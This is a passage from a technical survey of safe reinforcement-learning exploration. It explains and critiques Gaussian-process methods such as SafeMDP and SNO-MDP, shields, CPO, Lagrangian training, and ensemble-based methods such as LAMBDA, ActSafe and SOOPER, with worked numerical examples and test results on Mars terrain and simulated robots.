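A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Here the function is $c(s)$, the cost of being in state $s$, and it must stay at or below a limit $\tau$ in every state the agent visits. The designer chooses a kernel $k(s,s')$, which gives the covariance between the costs of two states and usually shrinks with distance. After noisy measurements $y$ at some states, the cost of any state $s$ has a normal distribution with mean and variance

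$$\mu(s)=k(s)^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad v(s)=k(s,s)-k(s)^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k(s),$$

where $k(s)$ lists the covariances between $s$ and the measured states, $K$ holds those among the measured states, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The confidence range is $\mu(s)$ plus or minus a multiple of $\sqrt{v(s)}$.

An agent faces a row of cells with a cost limit of 0.6. Before any data, each cell's cost has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the correlation is 0.88 between neighbours and 0.61 between cells two apart. Measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the agent's bounds lie two standard deviations either side of the mean. After the agent measures a cost of 0.1 in the first cell, the upper bound is 0.57 for the second cell, which is within the limit, and 0.86 for the third, which exceeds it.

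The agent moves to the second cell and measures 0.2. The third cell's upper bound drops to 0.57, so the agent can enter that cell too. The agent's estimate for the third cell is 0.23, higher than either measurement, because this kernel gives smooth functions more weight and the estimate therefore continues the upward trend.

### SafeMDP, which explores without getting trapped

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) introduces SafeMDP, an exploration method based on such ranges. The paper treats safety as a value that must stay above a threshold. If cost is the negative of that value, the lower bound on safety gives an upper bound on cost, $c^+$, and the upper bound on safety gives a lower bound on cost, $c^-$.

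The agent starts in a set of states that it knows to be safe. It also knows $L$, the most that cost can change per unit of distance $d$. If $\mathcal R_{t-1}$ is the current safe region, the agent certifies every state in

$$\mathcal L_t=\{s:\ c^+_t(s')+L\,d(s,s')\le\tau\ \text{ for some } s'\in\mathcal R_{t-1}\}.$$

The new region $\mathcal R_t$ contains only the certified states that the agent can reach in one step from $\mathcal R_{t-1}$ and from which it can return to $\mathcal R_{t-1}$ through certified states. The return may take many steps.

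The agent uses the lower bound on cost to find states worth measuring. A state in the safe region is an "expander" if a measurement there as low as $c^-$ would certify some new state. Suppose the limit is 0.466, cost changes by at most 0.1 per metre, and a state's cost lies between 0.2 and 0.35. The upper bound already certifies everything within 1.16 metres of that state, and a measurement of 0.2 would extend this to 2.66 metres. The state is an expander if an uncertified state lies between those two distances. The agent picks the expander with the widest range of possible costs, takes the shortest safe path to it and measures. It stops when all expanders have ranges narrower than a chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$.

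The return condition, or returnability, is stricter than the condition for the safe subgraph of Zuo and colleagues, which only requires that a safe action always remains. A rover on the flat floor of a crater always has safe actions, but if the walls are too steep to climb, it can never explore outside the crater. An agent that restarts after every episode can get trapped like this and still explore elsewhere in later episodes, but SafeMDP learns in one continuous run.

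Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually certifies every state it could safely reach if its cost estimates were accurate to within $\varepsilon$. This takes a finite number of measurements, which grows with the number of safe states and with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

The theorem requires a safe starting state and a cost function that is smooth as measured by the kernel, with a known bound on its roughness. The agent must also know where every action leads, and moves can't be random. These requirements are mild for a rover on a map, where driving north leads to the next cell north and only the steepness of the terrain is unknown.

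### SafeMDP on Mars terrain

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on height data from a Mars orbiter, covering 120 by 70 metres in one-metre cells. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but they set the safety limit at 25° to leave a margin. The Gaussian process modelled heights, from which the agent inferred the slope of each move. A move downhill could therefore be safe when the move back up was not. The area had a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave.

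In 525 iterations, the rover using SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach, without an unsafe move. Without the return condition, it soon got stuck. With the return condition but no slope limit, it drove over the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. Random exploration also ended in an unsafe move. Without expanders, the rover stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of iterations.

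The theorem doesn't cover this run. It sets the half-width of each range at $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations, with

$$\beta_t=2B+300\,I_t\log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $B$ is the bound on roughness and $I_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements can give about the cost. With $\delta=0.05$ and $t=525$, that is nearly 500 standard deviations even if $I_t$ is only 1. Turchetta and colleagues used $\beta_t=2$, or 1.4 standard deviations. If their model were exactly right, a move whose upper bound just met the limit would still break it with probability 8%. They say that they aimed for safety in each iteration, not over the whole run.

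They also had to tune the kernel to get both safety and good exploration. Tuning by trial and error is harmless on a recorded map, but a rover on Mars can't be tuned this way because a bad setting could cause an accident.

### SNO-MDP, which also collects reward

SafeMDP has no reward to maximise. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) adds one in SNO-MDP (short for "safe near-optimal"), which models the unknown reward with a second Gaussian process. The agent first expands the safe region much as SafeMDP does, then plans within it using upper bounds on rewards. It still combines pessimism about cost with optimism about reward, but applies them in sequence.

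Mapping the whole region wastes time if the best rewards are nearby. Wachi and Sui therefore let the agent stop early. The agent makes a test plan that may enter states whose safety is still uncertain, using high estimates of their rewards and low estimates of the rewards in the certified region. If this plan still stays in the certified region, the agent stops exploring. A more practical version weights each uncertain state by the probability that it is safe, but has no guarantee of near-optimal reward.

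The early stop can discard good options, because after stopping, the agent plans only over states that the test plan leads into. Suppose a corridor has three certified cells and nothing else is safe. The reward is known to be 1 at one end and 0 in the middle, and at the other end it could be anything from 0 to 5. The test plan uses the low estimate of 0 for the uncertain end, so it leads away from that cell and the agent never learns that cell's reward. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the truly best plan stays within the states the agent kept. The version without the early stop plans over the whole certified region, so the agent would try the uncertain cell.

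Wachi and Sui tested the methods on a 40-by-30 grid of Mars terrain with made-up rewards. SNO-MDP earned 0.81 of the reward that an agent with full knowledge earned when it used the practical early stop, 0.78 with the original early stop and 0.49 with neither. SafeMDP earned 0.34, and an earlier method that seeks reward while it explores earned 0.59, so SNO-MDP's advantage over that earlier method here came entirely from the early stop. No agent took an unsafe action.

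### Cheaper estimates and random moves

Gaussian processes become slow with more data, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements. CoLSAFE-MDP, by Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replaces them with a weighted average of the measurements within a distance $\lambda$. Each new measurement changes only the averages of nearby cells, so an update takes the same time however much data there is. If all measurements within that distance count equally, the confidence radius after $n$ of them is

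$$L\lambda+\frac{\sigma\sqrt{1+n}}{n}\sqrt{2\ln\Bigl(\frac{2S}{\delta}\sqrt{1+n}\Bigr)} .$$

The first term accounts for differences between a cell and its neighbours, and more data don't reduce it. With the Mars test's settings, the radius is 0.35 after one measurement and 0.12 after 25, and it never falls below 0.08.

In that test, exploration took 0.79 seconds with Murali and colleagues' method and 10.73 seconds with SNO-MDP. They also report that their method certified 1,979 safe states, compared with 674 for SNO-MDP. But the map is a 40-by-40 grid with only 1,600 cells, so 1,979 can't be a count of safe cells.

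CoLSAFE-MDP had no violations. SNO-MDP had one, with settings that Murali and colleagues had changed from the published ones. They took their own value of $L=0.08$ per cell from a test on synthetic terrain. At that value, the ground takes at least seven cells to go from flat to the unsafe slope of 29°. If the slope changes faster than that at a crater rim, the safety theorem doesn't apply.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the Gaussian-process approach to moves with uncertain results. The method adds a state to the safe region only if the agent can both reach it and return safely.

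### Shields

A shield is a program that checks a learning agent's actions against formal rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) expresses these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Its running example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. After the inflow valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds.

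The shield also needs a model of how water can enter and leave the tank. Water leaves at up to 1 litre per second, and it enters at between 1 and 2 litres per second while the valve is open. The model specifies only which flow rates are possible, without assigning them probabilities.

A solver treats the task as a game in which the environment makes the worst move the model allows. It finds every state from which the agent can obey the rule forever, and the shield blocks any action that might lead out of this set. Opening the valve can add 6 litres before it may close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Closing it can lower the level by 3 litres, so the valve has to stay open until the level reaches 4. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

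A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions, or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. If the shield replaces unsafe choices, the agent may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the real system behaves as the model allows, the agent never breaks the rule, whatever learning algorithm it uses. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation that no later choice can rule out.

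In a simulated car, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations without changing the score. The grid-world shields used exact models of the environment, so those tests don't show how well shields work when the model is wrong.

### When the hazard model is wrong

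A model that includes too many possibilities is safe but restrictive. If the tank's designer allowed for an inflow of 10 litres per second, the shield would forbid opening the valve above 69 litres, although opening it at 93 litres is safe.

A shield can allow unsafe actions if its model leaves something out. For example, if a faulty valve lets in 3 litres per second, the shield still permits opening it at 93 litres, which can add 9 litres and overflow the tank. Worse, the published construction stops protecting the tank once it detects the error. The shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so the solver counts the game as won when behaviour falls outside the model, and the shield allows every action from then on. Anyone who deploys such a shield would want it to raise an alarm or switch to a fallback instead.

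Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs a model, and argue that this need is unavoidable if the safe actions depend on the state.

### Shields built from data

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build the model from earlier data and put a confidence range around each unknown transition probability. The agent must keep the probability of breaking the rule below a threshold, even under the worst transition probabilities in those ranges. The shield tracks how much of this allowed probability is left, and the agent may randomise between actions as long as the amount it expects to use in the worst case does not exceed what is left.

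Suppose the remaining allowance is a 0.05 probability of breaking the rule. A safe action never leads to a violation, but a risky action may lead to a state where even the best policy breaks the rule with probability 0.3. If the data show only that the risky action leads to this state with probability at most 0.25, taking it could use $0.25\times0.3=0.075$, so the agent may take it at most two-thirds of the time. Once more data lower the upper bound to 0.15, the risky action uses at most 0.045, and the agent may always take it.

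This is close to pessimistic planning under an episode budget, with breaking the rule as the cost, so the guarantee is again an average over possible runs. The knowledge comes from a different source, though. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues need data from earlier runs or a simulator before the shield can start, and their guarantee doesn't cover collecting that data. They also note that shields built on learned dynamics, including neural world models, generally have no guarantee for a finite amount of data.

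*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield as the agent learns. In its experiments on an aircraft task, cautious estimates of the dynamics did not always lead to safer policies than other estimates did.

### Compared with an episode budget

| Method | Needed in advance | What stays safe | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP and DOPE | baseline policy and its expected cost | expected cost of every episode, with high probability | order $\sqrt K$ |
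| SafeMDP | safe start, smoothness of costs, deterministic dynamics | every state visited, with high probability | none, since it ignores reward |
| SNO-MDP | the same, and smoothness of rewards | every state visited, with high probability | none, but near-optimal after a finite time |
| Shield from a given model | formal rule and a model of every possible hazard | every step, if the model is right | none of its own |
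| Shield from data | formal rule and earlier data | probability of breaking the rule, with high confidence | none of its own |

A baseline policy is easier to check than the other kinds of prior knowledge, because its owner can run it and average the cost. Sampling a few points can't confirm a smoothness constant, because one sharp change between them would make it wrong. A hazard model may be wrong only about an event that has never happened. AlwaysSafe also relies on a known safety model, but it limits only the expected total cost of an episode.

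SafeMDP, SNO-MDP and a shield built from a given model protect the agent at every step. This matters for a single expensive machine such as a rover, because one fall into a crater ends the mission.

The results on reward are weaker. SNO-MDP's theorem bounds the time after which its policy is nearly optimal, but it allows a small loss at every later step, so the total loss can grow in proportion to time. Under OptPess-LP's bound, the average loss per episode goes to zero.

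When a shield is used, the learning algorithm still has to keep regret low. A shielded task is an ordinary Markov decision process with fewer actions and with the shield's memory added to the state, and Alshiekh and colleagues use this to show that standard learners still converge. By the same reasoning, an algorithm's regret bound for ordinary tasks still holds with a fixed shield, but regret is then measured against the best policy the shield allows. If opening the valve at 80 litres would save energy, but a shield based on an overcautious model blocks opening it above 69 litres, the agent misses that saving in every episode, however long it learns.

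## Neural networks, where confidence bounds become estimates

A robot that steers by camera almost never sees the same image twice, so it can't count its visits to a state. It also usually lacks features that make its dynamics linear, and Gaussian processes become slow with so much data. Engineers therefore use neural networks to choose actions and often to predict what happens next. A network can make a prediction for any image, but there are no visit counts to bound the prediction's error.

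The older methods measure the current policy's cost and correct the policy if that cost is too high, without using confidence bounds. Newer methods train several models and use their disagreement in place of a confidence radius, which lets them keep optimism about rewards and pessimism about costs.

Many of these papers discount future rewards and costs, multiplying those $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ just below 1. Wherever $\gamma$ appears below, $V_r$ and $V_c$ are discounted totals.

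### Constrained Policy Optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. CPO is now a common baseline, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on its update.

In each round, the agent runs its current policy $\pi_k$ and estimates the advantage of each action. The cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$ is the change in expected cost if the agent takes action $a$ once in state $s$ and otherwise keeps to $\pi_k$. The reward advantage $A_r$ is the same for reward. The next policy solves

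$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_\pi\quad & \mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A_r(s,a)\bigr]\\
\text{subject to}\quad & V_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A_c(s,a)\bigr]\le\tau,\\
& \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\rho .
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line keeps the new policy close to the old one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ.

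The averages can mispredict the new policy's cost because they run over states that the old policy visits. Suppose a robot walks to a ledge with probability 0.1 and, once there, steps off with probability 0.1, at a cost of 1. Its expected cost is 0.01. If an update doubles both probabilities, CPO predicts a cost of 0.03 because it adds up the effect of each change as if the other hadn't happened. The true cost is 0.04. With a budget of 0.03, CPO would accept this update.

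Achiam and colleagues bound this kind of error:

$$V_c(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\;\tau+\frac{\sqrt{2\rho}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy in any state. With $\rho=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the possible overrun is 1,400 times $\epsilon_c$. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound is uninformative unless $\epsilon_c$ is below about 0.07.

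The same paper derives a stricter update that would meet the budget in every round, given a safe starting policy and exact averages. Its steps would be too small to be useful, so CPO doesn't use it. CPO also replaces the objective and the constraint with linear approximations and estimates them from samples. If the resulting errors take the policy so far over budget that no nearby policy seems to meet the budget, the agent ignores reward for a round and reduces cost as fast as it can. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) notes that such recovery is often difficult and may not work well in practice.

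Achiam and colleagues add a safety factor by penalizing the agent for the probability, estimated by a learned model, that it will soon enter an unsafe state. This is pessimistic, but the penalty doesn't depend on how much data the model has.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested its algorithm, CPO, on simulated robots: a point, a four-legged walker and a humanoid. In one task, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. Averaged over five or ten runs, CPO kept the cost near the limit. The plotted costs include the advance charge, and the averages can hide single runs that exceeded the limit.

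### Lagrangian training with a controller

The other standard approach subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, as primal-dual methods do. A fixed weight is hard to choose. In the circle task with the four-legged robot, a weight of 1 led to very high costs, while with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

Lagrangian methods therefore adjust the Lagrange multiplier during training, which causes the same swings with neural networks as with small tables. In the same task, the robot kept roughly to its cost limit until about round 350, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier.

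Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrow a remedy from control engineering. The usual price depends only on the accumulated overrun, which engineers call integral control. Their method adds a term for the current overrun and another for how fast the cost is rising. With $e_k=V_c(\pi_k)-\tau$, the price is

$$p_k=\Bigl[K_P\,e_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\bigl[V_c(\pi_k)-V_c(\pi_{k-1})\bigr]_+\Bigr]_+,\qquad I_k=\bigl[I_{k-1}+e_k\bigr]_+ .$$

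The designer chooses the three constants. With $K_P=0.1$ and $K_I=0.01$, a sudden overrun of 30 immediately raises the price by 3 through the proportional term. The integral term alone would take ten rounds at that overrun to raise the price by the same amount.

Stooke and colleagues report less oscillation and the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals without touching hazards. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the controller and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after much tuning. In its test with a simulated car, the average cost per episode during training was 13.7 with the controller, 16.7 with ordinary Lagrangian training, 16.8 with CPO and 19.9 with no constraint.

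No choice of constants can make this method safe during learning, because it adjusts the penalty on cost only after a policy has incurred that cost. CPO predicts a new policy's cost before adopting it, but only from averages over its latest data. Neither method is more cautious about behaviour for which it has little data.

### Disagreement in place of a confidence radius

An ensemble is a group of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. They tend to agree where there are plenty of data and to differ where there are few. The standard deviation $\sigma(s,a)$ of their predictions can therefore play the part of a confidence radius. To plan pessimistically, the agent adds a multiple of it to the cost:

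$$c^+(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,\|\sigma(s,a)\| .$$

The extra term has the same purpose as the factor $HS$ in OptPess-LP.

Networks can agree and all be wrong. Suppose five networks have learned a car's braking distance from data on dry roads. On an icy road that looks much the same, all five may predict a stop within 20 metres. Their disagreement is small even though they have no data on ice, whereas a confidence radius based on visit counts would be at its largest.

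An ensemble is calibrated if its 95% ranges contain the true value 95% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Engineers can check this on data they have set aside and widen the ranges if necessary. But if those data also come from dry roads, the check can't reveal the problem with ice.

The multiplier $\lambda$ is also usually a guess, which designers tune by experiment. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) derives a value that makes the penalty large enough for a proof. But with $\gamma=0.99$, four state variables, costs of at most 1 and random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula gives a $\lambda$ nearly 3,000 times the multiplier that turns $\sigma$ into a valid confidence range.

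### LAMBDA, which takes the highest of five estimates

As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, present LAMBDA, which learns from camera images and uses both ends of its uncertainty. Its target is

$$\max_\pi\,\max_{P'}\,V_r(\pi;P')\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P''}\,V_c(\pi;P'')\le\tau,$$

where $P'$ and $P''$ are plausible models. They may differ, so the agent can judge a policy by one model's reward and another model's cost.

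LAMBDA gets its models more cheaply than an ensemble does. It trains one network and samples variations of its weights, guided by how much the weights move during training. For each policy update it

1. draws five models,
2. simulates 15 steps in each, with learned estimates for what comes after,
3. takes the highest of the five reward estimates and the highest of the five cost estimates,
4. improves the policy by gradient steps, with a price that rises with the estimated overrun.

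If the five cost estimates are 18, 20, 22, 24 and 27 and the budget is 25, LAMBDA treats the policy as over budget, even though the estimates average about 22.

Even if the sampled models described the uncertainty perfectly, the true cost would exceed the highest of the five samples one time in six, because it would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the six values. The algorithms with proofs typically accept a failure probability of 1% or 5% over the whole of learning. LAMBDA also has no enlarged reward bonus, so pessimism about costs could stop it from exploring, as in the one-step example for OptPess-LP.

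The test used six Safety Gym tasks, with five runs of each. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps and had a cost budget of 25. The table gives LAMBDA's reward as a multiple of PPO's, a standard algorithm with no constraint. It also gives the cost during training and at the end.

| Task | Reward relative to PPO | Cost per episode at the end | Cost per 1,000 steps of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 1.08 | 11.2 | 34 |
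| Point robot, goal, more hazards | 0.90 | 9.1 | 43 |
| Car, goal | 1.28 | 23.1 | 36 |
| Point robot, push a box | 0.20 | 21.4 | 17 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 0.29 | 21.7 | 38 |
| Four-legged robot, goal | 5.40 | 11.4 | 46 |

LAMBDA was the only method tested that was within budget at the end of training in every task. During training, however, its average cost exceeded the budget in five of the six. Yarden As and colleagues leave open how to meet the constraints while learning.

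LAMBDA's main safety advantage is that it needs fewer training steps. In the first task, its total training cost was about 34,000 over a million steps. A Lagrangian method had a slightly lower cost per step but trained for ten million steps, for a total cost of about 285,000.

LAMBDA's lead in reward depends on the task with the four-legged robot. Across the other five tasks, it averaged 0.75 of PPO's reward, while CPO averaged 0.98 but ended over the cost budget in all five. LAMBDA hardly learned to push the box because the box hid the goal from the camera. It succeeded when the researchers made the box partly transparent.

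### ActSafe and what it proves

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) is meant to close the gap that LAMBDA left. It splits learning into two stages. In the first, the agent ignores reward and explores by choosing policies that lead to places where its predictions are most uncertain. It may only use policies from a set it has certified as safe. After a fixed number of episodes, it looks for reward within that set.

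The set starts with policies that the agent knows to be safe. A new policy $\pi$ joins if some policy $\pi'$ already in the set has

$$\max_{P'}V_c(\pi';P')+D(\pi,\pi')\le\tau,$$

where $D$ limits how much the two policies' costs can differ. As the agent learns the dynamics, the first term falls and the set can grow.

The proof assumes that the agent knows the rewards and costs, and that the dynamics are smooth, with known bounds on their rate of change and complexity. It also assumes that the random disturbances are Gaussian with a known variance. Under these assumptions, a Gaussian process gives valid confidence bounds, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode. After enough episodes, the agent also finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best it could reach by expanding the safe set a given number of times.

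The required number grows as $H^6/\varepsilon^2$, along with other factors, so it can be very large. $H^6$ is a million for a ten-step episode and $10^{18}$ for a Safety Gym episode, which has 1,000 steps.

The measure $D$ is also very conservative. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each with a cost of at most 1 and disturbances of 0.01, and costs and dynamics change by at most one unit per unit of action. If two policies' actions always differ by 0.001, $D$ is 10.01, which is more than the highest possible cost of an episode, 10. The agent therefore couldn't use one of these policies to certify the other.

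### The version of ActSafe that runs

For tasks with cameras, ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. This takes it outside the proof in several ways:

- Disagreement between the networks has no proven relation to the true error.
- The designers set the pessimism weight $\lambda$ by hand.
- The optimiser, which should keep every intermediate policy within the pessimistic budget, requires unbiased estimates that the networks can't guarantee.
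- There is no initial safe policy. The agent gets 200,000 warm-up steps in which nothing penalises unsafe behaviour.

The warm-up is only 4% of training, but that is 200 full episodes. These are harmless in a simulator or under close supervision, but a robot on a public road would have no such warm-up period.

The practical version also certifies policies differently, by accepting any policy whose highest plausible cost is within budget. The resulting set is smaller than the theoretical one, according to As and colleagues, but it can include policies that are far from any known safe policy. These policies are still safe if the true dynamics lie within the ranges, so the problem is the quality of the ranges rather than the change in the set.

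In tests with Gaussian processes, ActSafe explored for ten episodes each on a pendulum and a cart with a pole, and incurred no cost. Over ten runs of five million steps in Safety Gym with camera images, it broke the limit far less after the warm-up than LAMBDA and CPO did, and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. When a simulated humanoid had to walk between poles without hitting them, ActSafe violated the limit, but much less often than an explorer with no safety constraint.

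Safety constraints can speed up exploration. On the cart-pole task with a hard-to-find reward, ActSafe succeeded after a million steps. The unconstrained explorer failed after a million steps and succeeded after 1.25 million, because it spent time learning about unsafe states that the best safe policy never visits.

### SOOPER, which falls back within an episode

Wendl and colleagues replace the warm-up with a baseline policy, usually one trained in a simulator. SPiDR, a 2025 method, can produce this policy by training it across simulators with different physical settings and adding the simulators' disagreement to the cost.

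The new algorithm, SOOPER, starts each episode with an ambitious policy and switches to the baseline when the budget runs low. Before each action, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the baseline. It takes the action if the sum is below the budget. With a budget of 5 and an estimate of 2.5, the agent takes the action if it has incurred a cost of 2, but uses the baseline if it has incurred 3.

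The agent learns its ambitious policy in simulated episodes that end as soon as this rule would switch to the baseline. At that point the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the baseline would earn from there, so it learns to avoid the switch wherever it can do better. Ordinary learning methods work because the budget no longer appears as a constraint. A bonus for disagreement leads the agent to explore uncertain states, both to find reward and to expand what it can do safely. If rewards and costs are also unknown, SOOPER uses upper bounds on both, as OptPess-LP does.

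Wendl and colleagues state that the expected cost stays within budget in every episode, under assumptions like those of ActSafe. The published rule doesn't guarantee this when costs are rare and large. Suppose a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, the budget is 0.01, and the baseline never crashes. The incurred cost is zero until a crash happens, so the rule allows an action with a 0.9% chance of a crash at every step. Over ten steps, the chance of a crash is 8.6%, so the expected cost is 0.086, nearly nine times the budget, even if the agent knows the dynamics perfectly.

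The rule could instead count each action's extra *expected* cost over the baseline, whether or not the crash occurs. On average, these amounts add up to the policy's total expected cost minus the baseline's. The agent could then take only one such action per episode.

The regret bound has the form $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt K$, where $\Gamma$ is the maximum information about the dynamics that data from $K$ episodes can provide. Unlike ActSafe's theorem, it covers reward earned while learning. The bound on average regret goes to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $K^{1/7}$, which holds for very smooth dynamics but can fail for rougher ones.

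### Tests in simulators and on a real car

Wendl and colleagues trained baselines in simulators and then changed the physics, for example the length of a pole or the strength of a motor. The tasks included a walker, a humanoid and a race car, with five runs each. They recorded the highest average cost at any point in training, a stricter measure than the cost at the end. SOOPER stayed within the limit in every task and earned at least about as much reward as any other method that did. It also stayed within the limit when the baseline was trained on two million recorded steps instead of in a simulator.

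The hardware test used a small remote-controlled car that chose its actions 60 times a second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres, and faster collisions incurred a higher cost. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the baseline's reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. In a second test, with a baseline trained on about ten minutes of real driving, the cost also stayed within the limit.

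This is better evidence than a simulation, because a simulator can't model the car's delays and tyre grip exactly. But five runs on one track, with a limit on average cost, provide little evidence about rare accidents.

The baseline also helped the agent learn. In one simulated task, when the fallback was a hand-written rule that just brakes, the agent stayed safe but learned more slowly than with a trained baseline. Agents that used a fallback only for safety and learned everything else from scratch hadn't succeeded after 200 episodes.

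### Removing optimism or pessimism

All three methods come with tests of this kind. LAMBDA's test used the average of the five estimates instead of the highest. The resulting policies were less safe and earned less, and the agent failed to learn the button task. Because this change removes both optimism and pessimism, the test doesn't show which mattered.

The ActSafe tests better separate the effects of optimism and pessimism. Without pessimism, the agent broke the limits of the pendulum and cart tasks while exploring, and later earned more reward. Pessimism also helped when the researchers trained an agent in one simulator and moved it to another with different motors and floor friction, though it sometimes reduced reward. Without the bonus for uncertainty, the agent did much worse on tasks with rare rewards.

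Experiments with SOOPER on the cart-pole task varied the sizes of the pessimism term and the exploration bonus. More pessimism made the agent meet the cost limit more reliably but reduced its reward. Regret was lowest with a medium exploration bonus, because the safe region hardly grew with a small one and the agent spent too long exploring with a large one.

The theory also predicts that rewards need a larger bonus *because* costs are overstated. SOOPER has a separate term for this, but the experiment changed it together with the ordinary exploration bonus, so it doesn't test that prediction.
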